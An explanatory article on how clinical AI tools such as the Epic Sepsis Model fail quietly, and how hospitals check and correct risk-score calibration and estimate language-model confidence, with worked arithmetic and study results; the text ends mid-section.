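# Calibrated confidence, audit trails and drift control for AI systems in clinical use

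## How AI systems in clinical use fail without anyone noticing

Hospitals and clinics use three broad kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care. A risk score uses a patient's record to estimate the chance of an event, such as a cardiac arrest or a return to hospital. An image reader marks what may be disease on a scan, a tissue slide or a photograph. A language model, a system trained on text, writes material such as a draft visit note, a reply to a patient's message or a list of possible diagnoses. Doctors and nurses remain responsible for what happens next, but they usually see only the system's output.

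Several steps lie between the patient's data and that end product. Take a score for sepsis, the condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Nurses and laboratory staff enter pulse, temperature and blood counts into the electronic health record. About every 15 minutes, software multiplies each item by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches the alert threshold the hospital has chosen, a warning appears on a screen. The nurse or doctor who reads it decides whether to examine the patient, draw blood cultures, start antibiotics or carry on as before.

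An image reader works in much the same way, except that it analyses pixels instead of blood counts and marks the scan instead of issuing a warning. A language model often gives the clinician fluent prose without a number, so the clinician has to guess from the wording how far to rely on it. Wording is a poor guide. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that language models often deliver false statements in a confident and convincing tone. It cites evidence that automated scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a note, made errors in 70% of the notes they produced.

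### The first Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of quiet failure is a sepsis risk score from Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum of the kind just described, with the weights kept small so that chance patterns in the training data count for less. Epic fitted it to pooled records from three health care organisations. Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher at the University of Michigan, explained the score in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percent chance that a patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours.

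Epic reported that the model reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. It is 0.5 for random scoring and 1.0 for perfect ranking.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first published check of those figures from outside the company. It compared the model's scores with outcomes for 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Michigan sent an alert at a score of 6 or more, which is within the range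 Epic recommended. The table below shows the results at that threshold. The paper gives the totals for stays, alerts, sepsis cases and missed cases, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (score of 6 or more) | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The system raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, so its sensitivity (the share of true cases flagged) was 33%. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were correct, was 12% (843 of 6,971). A patient chosen at random had a 7% chance of sepsis, so an alert less than doubled that probability.

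The model correctly flagged 843 patients, but clinicians were already treating many of them. Only 183 of the 843 had not received timely antibiotics. That figure probably matters most to a hospital, because those are the patients whose care a warning could have changed. It amounts to one useful alert in about 38.

Wong and colleagues also plotted stated risk against observed outcomes and judged the model's calibration to be poor. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reported another result of the study that gives a rough sense of the gap. Clinicians who reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6 would have had to see 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours. If a score of 6 means a 6% chance over six hours,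 and the risk is spread evenly, about 4 in 100 should have developed sepsis within four hours, but fewer than 1 in 100 did.

Epic disputed the conclusions, arguing that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would be expected to produce more false alarms. It also pointed to a hospital group in South Carolina where use of the model was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. A higher threshold would have cut the false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases that Michigan's setting missed, and the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The reduction in deaths could be due to the model or to the extra attention to sepsis that often comes with a new alert, and the association does not show which.

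Michigan's poor result was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the model and found an AUROC of 0.65, with results at individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic released a second, better version in 2022, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

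### Perfect ranking, wrong risks

The Epic model did badly on both discrimination and calibration, but these are separate properties. A model can discriminate perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. In an invented example, a model scores ten patients. It gives two of them an 80% risk of sepsis, and both develop it. It gives the other eight a 40% risk, and none of them does.

The model ranks the patients perfectly. In all sixteen possible pairings of a septic patient with a healthy one, the septic patient has the higher score, so the AUROC is 1.0. But the stated risks are too high overall. They add up to 4.8 predicted cases (2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.4), and only two occurred. If the true risk in the group of eight were 40%, about three of them should have had sepsis. None did, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time (0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017).

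If all ten scores are halved, the AUROC stays at 1.0 because it depends only on the order of the patients, but the predicted number of cases drops to 2.4. A developer who reports only the AUROC therefore has not shown whether the percentages match the actual risk. With the original scores, a hospital that sends alerts at 30% would alert on all ten patients and be right about two, a PPV of 20%. At a threshold of 50%, it would alert on two and be right about both. To choose sensibly between those thresholds, the hospital needs to know how often patients with a score of 40% turn out to be cases.

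### Three failures and how they feed one another

Three separate things went wrong with the Epic model, and other clinical systems can suffer from any of them alone.

One such failure is overconfidence, where stated confidence is higher than the rate at which the system is right. When a score of 6 out of 100 triggers a sepsis alert, the alert conveys more confidence than the score does. The absence of an alert can also mislead. At Michigan, no alert fired in 1,709 hospital stays in which the patient had sepsis, and clinicians could have taken that as reassurance. An image reader shows the same fault when it confidently marks healthy tissue as abnormal, as does a language model when it writes fluently about a drug the patient never took.

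Another is reasoning that users cannot inspect. The Epic model was a logistic regression, so anyone with the weights could have worked through a score by hand, but Epic kept the details proprietary. One of the Michigan investigators told ContagionLive, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, that without independent evaluation it is hard to know how far to trust a confidential information sheet. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who knew that would have realized that some high scores reflected the doctor's own prescription. Image readers and language models are harder to inspect because their outputs depend on patterns spread over many layers of numerical weights, so publishing the weights would not give a clinician a readable reason.

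The remaining failure is that no record or monitoring was in place to expose the error. About three years passed between the Epic model's release and its first independent validation. Clinicians used it throughout, but they saw its alerts one patient at a time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that staff at the bedside can recognise an output that contradicts the patient in front of them, but poor calibration shows up only across a whole population, and routine use of the Epic model did not reveal it. No outside body was collecting the cases either. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* pointed out that nobody has to file a central report when faulty AI deprives a patient of appropriate care.

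An audit trail would have helped. This is a time-ordered record that lets someone later reconstruct an output and the response to it. For a sepsis score, it should include at least the inputs, the model version, the score, the time of the alert and what the clinician then did. A hospital that regularly reviews such records can also catch drift, which is change over time in patients, data, practice or the model itself that alters how well the system performs. In the first wave of COVID-19, daily sepsis alerts across 24 US hospitals rose by 43% even though the hospitals had emptied about a third of their beds. Sicker patients explain part of the rise, and a loss of accuracy may explain some of the rest. Michigan paused its alerts because nurses there had complained that the volume was untenable.

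Each failure makes the others worse. For example, a patient has a fever after an operation but no infection. A doctor takes a blood culture and prescribes antibiotics as a precaution. The prescription raises the patient's sepsis score and triggers an alert. The night team takes the alert as independent support for the diagnosis and continues the antibiotics. No one can inspect the score to see that the prescription helped raise it. Weeks later, an analyst checks the model's accuracy against a common research definition of sepsis, which requires a blood culture and antibiotics close together, plus signs of organ trouble, which surgery itself can cause. The patient meets this definition, so the analyst counts the false alarm as a correct alert.

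The last step has some support in the literature. In their 2026 study of the second version, Wong and colleagues acknowledged that alerts may inflate the model's measured accuracy by changing when clinicians order cultures and antibiotics. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new model went live at their four health systems, which suggests that the effect was small there. But those hospitals had already been using the old model's alerts, so the comparison is weak evidence about a hospital that introduces sepsis alerts for the first time.

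The usual safeguard is a clinician who is expected to catch the system's errors, but AHRQ doubts that people do this reliably. Research on automation in other fields shows that people monitor a system less closely when it is seldom wrong and rely on it more when they are busy. Even an attentive clinician has little basis for judging an output if the system gives no reason for it and the clinician never learns how earlier outputs turned out.

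### Faults that better confidence and better records cannot repair

Calibration, explanation, logging and monitoring are all based on the assumption that the system predicts the right thing at a useful time. The Epic model fell short in both what it predicted and when.

The sepsis model's developers used billing codes to identify which past patients had sepsis. Hospitals and departments bill differently, as Singh noted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and billing is an unreliable sign of who was ill. The developers also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Recalibrating such a model, which means adjusting its output probabilities without changing the underlying model, would give accurate probabilities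 of the wrong event. The same problem occurs outside sepsis. Sánchez's review also includes an audit of a widely used score that used the cost of care as a proxy for illness, which understates the needs of ill people who get little care.

Training a model on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes does not solve the labelling problem. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a study in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real sepsis cases and marked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a point 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the consensus definition on which many newer models are trained. A model that perfectly predicted when a patient would meet Sepsis-3, and gave two or three hours' warning, would still alert most of these clinicians too late.

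*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how the first Epic model's AUROC changed when late scores were excluded, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin flip, with only the scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis). Some of that fall may be because early scores draw on fewer laboratory results. But in 85% of the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the criteria, so the early scores are the ones that could have given a clinician new information. Recalibration would not have improved their AUROC, because rescaling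 the scores does not change how patients rank.

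## Checking and correcting a risk score

Many models rank patients well, unlike the first Epic Sepsis Model, but their risk estimates are too high or too low. A hospital can detect this with simple arithmetic on its own records, and it can often correct the estimates without changing the model.

Miscalibration can nearly double the number of people selected for treatment without noticeably changing the AUROC. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which researchers had tested on 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were almost the same (0.771 and 0.776), but QRISK2 was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 206 for NICE Framingham.

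All the checks need two columns of data: the model's predicted risk for each patient, and whether the patient then had the event. In the invented example below, a model has scored 1,000 patients. The hospital sends an alert at a predicted risk of 50%, so only the 100 patients in the third row trigger one. The model ranks patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.73.

| Patients | Stated risk | Observed rate | Expected events | Observed events |
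|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 4% | 30 | 24 |
| 300 | 20% | 12% | 60 | 36 |
| 100 | 60% | 35% | 60 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 15% (average) | 9.5% | 150 | 95 |

### The checks in order

In the formulas, p is a patient's stated risk, y is 1 if the patient had the event and 0 if not, and N is the number of patients. The quickest check is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), which divides the number of events by the sum of the stated risks:

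O:E = Σy / Σp

A ratio below 1 means the model overstates risk. In the example, the ratio is 95/150, or 0.63. The ratio uses only totals, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that overstates risk for half its patients and understates it by the same amount for the other half has a perfect ratio of 1.

The calibration intercept measures the same thing on another scale. The odds of a risk p are p/(1 − p), and L is the natural logarithm of those odds. The analyst fits a logistic regression in which L has a fixed weight of 1 and only the constant α can vary:

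log-odds of the event = α + L

The intercept should be 0, and a negative value, such as the −0.64 in the example, means the score overstates risk. As a check, the intercept adds little to the O:E ratio and misses the same errors, but it can also be used to correct the score.

For the calibration slope, the analyst lets the weight vary as well:

log-odds of the event = α + βL

The slope is β, and its target is 1. A slope below 1 means the stated risks are too extreme: apart from any general error in level, they are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. A common cause is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data. The example's slope is 0.76. The slope does not measure the overall level of risk, so it has to be read with the intercept or the O:E ratio. Van Calster and colleagues warn in the 2019 paper that even an intercept near 0 and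 a slope near 1 do not guarantee accurate risks, because a straight line can average out a curved pattern of error.

A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, shows such patterns. The analyst sorts patients by stated risk, usually into five or ten groups of equal size, and plots each group's average stated risk against its observed rate. Accurate risks fall on the diagonal. In the example, the first point lies just under the line and the last lies 25 percentage points under it. The plot depends on where the analyst divides the groups, and patients with quite different risks can share a group. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, therefore prefer a smoothed curve with confidence intervals, and they rate it above all single-number summaries of calibration. They also advise against the older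 Hosmer–Lemeshow test, because its p-value doesn't show the size or direction of the error and a poorly calibrated score can pass if the sample is small.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated risk and what happened:

Brier = (1/N) Σ(p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, but the score mixes calibration with discrimination and depends on how common the event is. Giving every patient the average risk scores 0.25 when half of them have the event and 0.09 when one in ten does, so a model's score is most useful when compared with that baseline. In the example, the model scores 0.0857, barely better than the 0.0860 from giving all 1,000 patients the average risk of 9.5%. It would have scored 0.0775 if it had given each group's true rate. Poor calibration cancelled almost everything the model gained by ranking patients, though the Brier score alone would not show that calibration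 was the cause.

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in the reliability diagram, weighting each group g by its number of patients n:

ECE = Σ (n_g/N) × |average stated risk − observed rate|

For the example, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.055. The average error is 5.5 points, but the score overstates risk by 25 points in the group that triggers alerts. That group accounts for nearly half of the ECE, yet the average is far below 25 points because the other 900 patients have much smaller errors. The ECE also omits the direction of each error and changes with the grouping. A hospital that uses alerts also needs to know the gap between stated and observed risk among patients above the alert threshold.

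### Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's second sepsis model ranks patients better than the first, but its scores are not percentages, and the same score can mean different things at different hospitals. The model consists of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Epic lets each health system tune the model on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters from 2023 to 2025 at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first model.

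To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold score that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one. It was 14 at Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A patient with a score of 30 would be above the threshold at the first two and below it at the others. The PPV at these thresholds ranged from 0.13 to 0.26, so at least 74% of alerts were false at every site.

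By those figures, a doctor who read the score as a percentage would have overestimated the risk of sepsis at all four sites. At Emory, every patient who triggered an alert had reached a score of 37 or more, but only 25% had sepsis. The PPV was also below the threshold score at the other three sites.

The AUROCs also somewhat overstate the model's performance. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital that is slow to run blood counts would get less from the model than its AUROC suggests.

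Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, recorded version 2's scores at Mass General Brigham without showing them to clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters, the locally trained model had an AUROC of 0.89 against the definition of sepsis it was trained on. They state that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%.

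The ECE in that study was 0.05, and Dutta and colleagues judged the calibration to be relatively poor. Only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, so a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a lower ECE, 0.029. For a rare event, an ECE means little without the event rate for comparison.

When a score updates every 15 minutes, the analyst also has to decide which score to check and over what period. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared two approaches on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, using version 2 with an alert threshold of 25 and no local tuning. Taking the peak score from each stay gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. Checking the scores hour by hour against what happened in the next eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of 4%, or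 about 24 false alerts for each true one.

The first method makes the model look better because it takes the peak score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis but from the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore discards early false alarms in patients who fell ill later. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences. To check calibration, the analyst should count events over the same period the score is supposed to cover, such as six hours for a score that gives six-hour risk.

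### Checking each subgroup

A model can pass every check for the whole hospital and still be wrong for large groups within it. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a risk of 20%. Of the 500 men, 30% have the event, and of the 500 women, 10% do. The O:E ratio is 1, the ECE is 0 and the reliability diagram has a single point on the diagonal. But the model understates the men's risk by 10 percentage points and overstates the women's by the same amount. The remedy is to repeat the sequence of checks separately for each group.

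Comparing AUROCs between groups does not show whether the risk score is calibrated within each group. Wong and colleagues compared AUROCs for version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those that followed each group's rate of sepsis. Halving every risk estimate for one group would not have changed that group's AUROC.

The Tufts results suggest that the same score may carry a higher risk in a young patient than in an old one. Among patients under 34, 23% of alerts were correct, compared with 14% among those over 69, although sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. At the shared threshold of 25, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older group. But the younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, and the 23% figure is based on about 19 correct alerts.

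Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes that health systems demand a calibration plot for each relevant group before deploying a model, and that they consider recalibrating separately for any group whose plot shows poor calibration. Kelly concedes that combinations such as age and ethnicity may leave too few patients for this. A small group usually provides only enough data to adjust the intercept.

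### Correcting the percentages

For each correction, the analyst uses data from recent local patients with known outcomes to fit a formula that corrects the stated risk, then tests the formula on patients whose data were not used to fit it. The table shows what four common methods do to the example.

| Patients | Observed rate | Original risk | Intercept update | Logistic recalibration | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
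|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4% | 5% | 2.7% | 4% | 3.4% | 4% |
| 300 | 12% | 20% | 11.6% | 12% | 17.1% | 12% |
| 100 | 35% | 60% | 44.1% | 35% | 61.3% | 35% |

An intercept update adds the calibration intercept to every patient's log-odds. A risk of 60% has log-odds of 0.41. Adding −0.64 gives about −0.23, which converts back to 44%. The method needs the least data because it estimates only one number. It makes the total number of predicted events match the total observed, but it does not change the slope. In the example, the updated model still overstates risk in the high-risk group by 9 points. In the low-risk group, where the original model slightly overstated risk, the updated model understates it by a third. This understatement could harm patients if the hospital uses low scores to send people home.

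*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts serious coronary aneurysms (bulges in the heart's arteries) in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Only 2.4% of the training patients had such aneurysms, so the researchers oversampled, adding artificial cases until aneurysm cases made up 49% of the training data. Oversampling is a common way to help a model learn about a rare event, but it also makes the model overestimate how common the event is.

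At a second hospital, where 9.7% of 443 children had the aneurysms, the O:E ratio was 0.21, which implies an average predicted risk of about 46%. An intercept update brought the ratio to 1.00 and cut the Brier score from 0.241 to 0.089, but the slope stayed near 0.7 and predicted risks above 20% were still too high. Giving every child the same 9.7% risk would have produced about the same Brier score, 0.088. The model's AUROC was only 0.69, so it had little ability to rank children by risk, which limited what recalibration could achieve.

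Logistic recalibration estimates the intercept and the slope together. Platt scaling is much the same method, often applied to a model's raw score. In the example, the new log-odds are −0.93 + 0.76L, which turns 60% into 35% and also corrects the risks for the other two groups. The method needs patients with and without the event across the whole range of risk, because a few unusual patients at one end can distort the slope. It also assumes that a straight line on the log-odds scale can describe the error. If the model is accurate up to 30% and far too high above that, the fitted line will fall between the two patterns and may make accurate risks less accurate.

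Recalibration also changes who gets an alert. In the example, the highest corrected risk is 35%, so a hospital that kept its threshold at 50% would send no more alerts. The 2024 paper by Van Calster and colleagues reports a real case in which a model understated risk instead. ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an O:E ratio of 1.23 in 894 women, of whom 434 had cancer. Logistic recalibration brought the ratio to 1.00, which was guaranteed because the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same women. The AUROC was still 0.91.

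The researchers kept the usual threshold of 10% for recommending more extensive surgery. Sensitivity rose from 95% to 98%, but specificity, the share of women with benign tumours whom the model correctly left below the threshold, fell from 64% to 42%. The model flagged about 13 more cancers and 105 more benign tumours, or about eight benign tumours for each extra cancer. A threshold of 10% implies that up to nine unnecessary operations are acceptable for each necessary one, so by that standard the trade-off was just worthwhile. A surgical department should still know about the extra false positives before the switch.

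Temperature scaling is most common with neural networks, including image readers. The network produces a raw score z for each possible answer and converts those scores into probabilities. The analyst divides every raw score by a single number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

probability of answer k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

If an image reader gives three diagnoses raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, it assigns the first a probability of 94%. Dividing the scores by a temperature, T, of 2 lowers that probability to 74% without changing the leading diagnosis. The analyst chooses the T that best fits a labelled set of local images. A modest set is enough because T is a single number.

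The method suits a model that is too confident in all its answers. It can make a yes-or-no risk score worse, because it moves all the risks towards 50% or all of them away from it, and cannot lower them all. In the example, most patients are at low risk and their stated risks are too high, so the best-fitting temperature is about 0.88, which pushes risks away from 50%. That improves the figures for 900 patients but raises the stated risk in the alert group from 60% to 61%, when the true rate is 35%.

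The only assumption isotonic regression makes about the shape of the error is that a higher score should never mean a lower risk. The analyst sorts patients from lowest to highest score and gives each one a value of 0 or 1 for their actual outcome. Wherever a patient or group has a lower value than the one before it, the analyst merges the two and gives everyone in the merged group its average outcome, repeating this until the values never fall. Five patients with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1 end up with risks of 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%.

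In this example, isotonic regression assigns a 100% risk to anyone with a high score, based on only two patients. Larger samples reduce this problem, but the top of the score range, which triggers alerts, usually has the fewest patients. If one step contains 20 patients and seven had the event, the corrected risk is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 57%. Isotonic regression is therefore suitable only when each part of the range contains many events. It also assigns the same risk to many patients, which loses some of the original ranking.

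### When the disease is more or less common

A hospital may know that a condition is more common among its patients than it was where the developers trained the model, but have no linked outcomes yet. If the original model was well calibrated, a correction can start from the two prevalences alone. It multiplies each patient's odds by

(new prevalence odds) / (old prevalence odds)

If prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the prevalence odds go from 0.111 to 0.25, and the multiplier is 2.25. A patient with a stated risk of 30% has odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 2.25 gives 0.96, which is a risk of about 49%.

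The calculation assumes that only the proportion of patients with the disease has changed. People with the disease must have the same spread of test results, ages and symptoms in both places, and so must people without it. Oversampling nearly meets that assumption, because the developers changed the proportion themselves. In the Kawasaki study, going from 49% back to 2.4% multiplies the odds by about 0.025, so a stated risk of 50% becomes 2.5%.

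The assumption often fails between real hospitals. If a disease is more common at the new hospital because its patients are older, a model that uses age already gives those patients higher risks, and the correction would count age twice. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) describe a model for coronary artery disease in people with chest pain. The disease was present in 31% of the patients used to develop the model and 44% of the patients used to test it later in Innsbruck, Austria. The correction would have multiplied every patient's odds by 1.75. But the model already overstated risk in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so the correction would have made the overstatement worse. Refitting the model's weights on local patients improved the calibration.

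Equal prevalence is no guarantee either. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a model to predict which thyroid cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. This happened in 15.2% of patients at the hospital that developed the model and 14.8% at a second hospital, so the prevalence correction would have left the risk scores almost unchanged. The AUROC was also similar, at 0.896 in the first hospital's test patients and 0.892 at the second.

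The model overestimated risk at the second hospital, where the O:E ratio was 0.61 and the slope was 0.30. The 43 patients in the highest-risk group had an average predicted risk of 68%, and 37% of them had the outcome. The second hospital's patients were older and far more likely to carry one of the mutations the model relied on, which may explain part of the error. But the slope was already 0.37 in the first hospital's own test patients, for whom the model predicted less than half the true risk overall. Some of the problem therefore existed before the model was used at the second hospital, and overfitting to 32 training cases is a likely cause.

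### How many events a local check needs

The number of events matters more than the number of patients. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large dataset to find how large a sample gave stable results. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, give the usual rule as 100 patients with the event and 100 without it for the AUROC and calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve.

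Riley and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model and tested it 100 times, each time on only 100 patients with about 43 events. On the calibration curves, observed risk ranged from 0% to about 30% for patients with a stated risk under 5%, and from about 60% to 100% for those with a stated risk of 90%. A hospital that ran one such test could easily have adjusted a model that needed no correction.

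The second thyroid hospital had 18 events. A rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval for its O:E ratio at about 0.35 to 0.87. The model probably overstates risk there, but those patients alone are too few to set a correction from.

Riley and colleagues treat the round numbers as a starting point and recommend calculating a sample size for the model in question. The analyst enters the expected event rate, the AUROC, the spread of stated risks and the precision required into free software (pmvalsampsize), which returns the sample size. The result depends heavily on the precision requested. Zhang and colleagues used this tool to calculate a minimum of 330 children and 33 events, which they exceeded, with 43 events. Even so, the confidence interval for the O:E ratio after recalibration ran from 0.66 to 1.53, so the corrected risks could still be about 50% too high or a third too low.

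If sepsis occurs in 3% of stays, a hospital needs about 6,700 stays to collect 200 events, which takes a large hospital only months. At the main hospital in Zhang and colleagues' study, 2.4% of the 2,334 children recorded over about five years had serious aneurysms. At that rate, collecting 200 events would take almost two decades, and patients and treatments would change in that time. For conditions that rare, hospitals have to pool their data. A hospital that must work with a small sample of its own can still estimate the intercept and slope, which Van Calster and colleagues consider defensible in their 2019 paper, and leave the full calibration curve until it has more events.

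## Judging how sure a language model is

Checking a risk score requires a stated risk and an outcome for each patient. When a language model writes "this is most likely a pulmonary embolism" (a blood clot in the lung), it gives no numerical risk, and a person has to decide whether the diagnosis was right.

The model does compute probabilities as it writes, but they apply to pieces of text. It builds an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every candidate for the next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it used gives the probability of the whole answer:

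p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token T | all earlier tokens)

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the chance that the model would produce that exact wording, not the chance that the answer is true. Suppose a model would write "pulmonary embolism" 40% of the time, "PE" 30%, "a clot in the lung" 20% and "pneumonia" 10%. The most likely wording has a probability of 40%, yet 90% of the answers name the same disease. Length also lowers the figure. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of 12%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual correction, which is to take the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. That brings the example back to 90% but doesn't combine different wordings of the same answer. A longer answer may also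 have the diagnosis right and the dose wrong, which makes it unclear what a single probability would refer to.

### Five ways to obtain a number

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost | Works through a vendor's interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | The question and the answer | One short reply | Yes |
| Token probabilities | The model's score for each candidate token | Almost none | Only if the vendor releases the scores |
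| Agreement among repeated answers | 10 to 20 answers to the same question | 10 to 20 times the cost of one answer, plus grouping | Yes |
| Separately trained estimator | Past answers that experts have marked right or wrong | Almost none, or up to 20 more answers, depending on its inputs | Yes, unless it uses the model's internal values |
| Training that rewards calibrated confidence | The model's weights and many marked questions | A training run, then almost nothing | Not through an ordinary one |

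The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026), which deals with medical image models, uses a typical prompt. It repeats the question and the model's answer, then asks only for an integer from 0 to 100 giving the chance that the answer is correct. Software divides the integer by 100, or records 0.5 if the reply has no valid number. Small choices in the prompt can change the result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own rather than the user's. The number is generated text, and nothing forces it to match how often the model is right, so it needs the same checks as a risk score.

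Token probabilities are most useful when a single token contains the whole answer, as in a multiple-choice question. When the model answers, software reads its raw scores for A, B, C and D and converts them into probabilities that add up to 100%. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but users of commercial models depend on the vendor. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) obtained these probabilities for OpenAI's GPT-4o but not for its newer GPT-5. Even when the probabilities are available, they may be too high. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but that later training to follow instructions and please human raters worsens their calibration.

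For the agreement method, software sends the same question 10 to 20 times, with the model set to vary its answers, and takes the share of replies that match the most common one. Free text needs an extra step, because "PE" and "pulmonary embolism" should count as the same answer. A second model therefore groups the replies by meaning. Semantic entropy, which Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, trace to work from 2023, measures how widely the replies spread over those groups:

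H = −Σ p_g ln(p_g)

Here p_g is the share of replies in group g. If ten replies split into seven for pulmonary embolism, two for pneumonia and one for a heart attack, H is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if each meant something different. Without the grouping, three different wordings among the seven "pulmonary embolism" replies would raise H to about 1.56 and make the model look less certain than it is. An analyst still has to convert H into a probability, using answers marked right or wrong.

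Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree takes few tokens when the answers are short. In Byun and colleagues' tests on medical images, an open-ended answer averaged 7 tokens, so ten answers took 72 tokens, compared with 40 for one answer with a stated confidence. Ten versions of a 600-token visit note would take 6,000 tokens, and probably no two would have exactly the same meaning. The method also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because agreement shows only that the model is consistent.

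A separately trained estimator predicts whether an answer is right. Experts mark a set of past answers, and an analyst fits a model to whatever signals are available. Platt scaling of the stated confidence is the simplest version, with one input. Byun and colleagues add a second:

confidence = σ(a·c + b·h + d)

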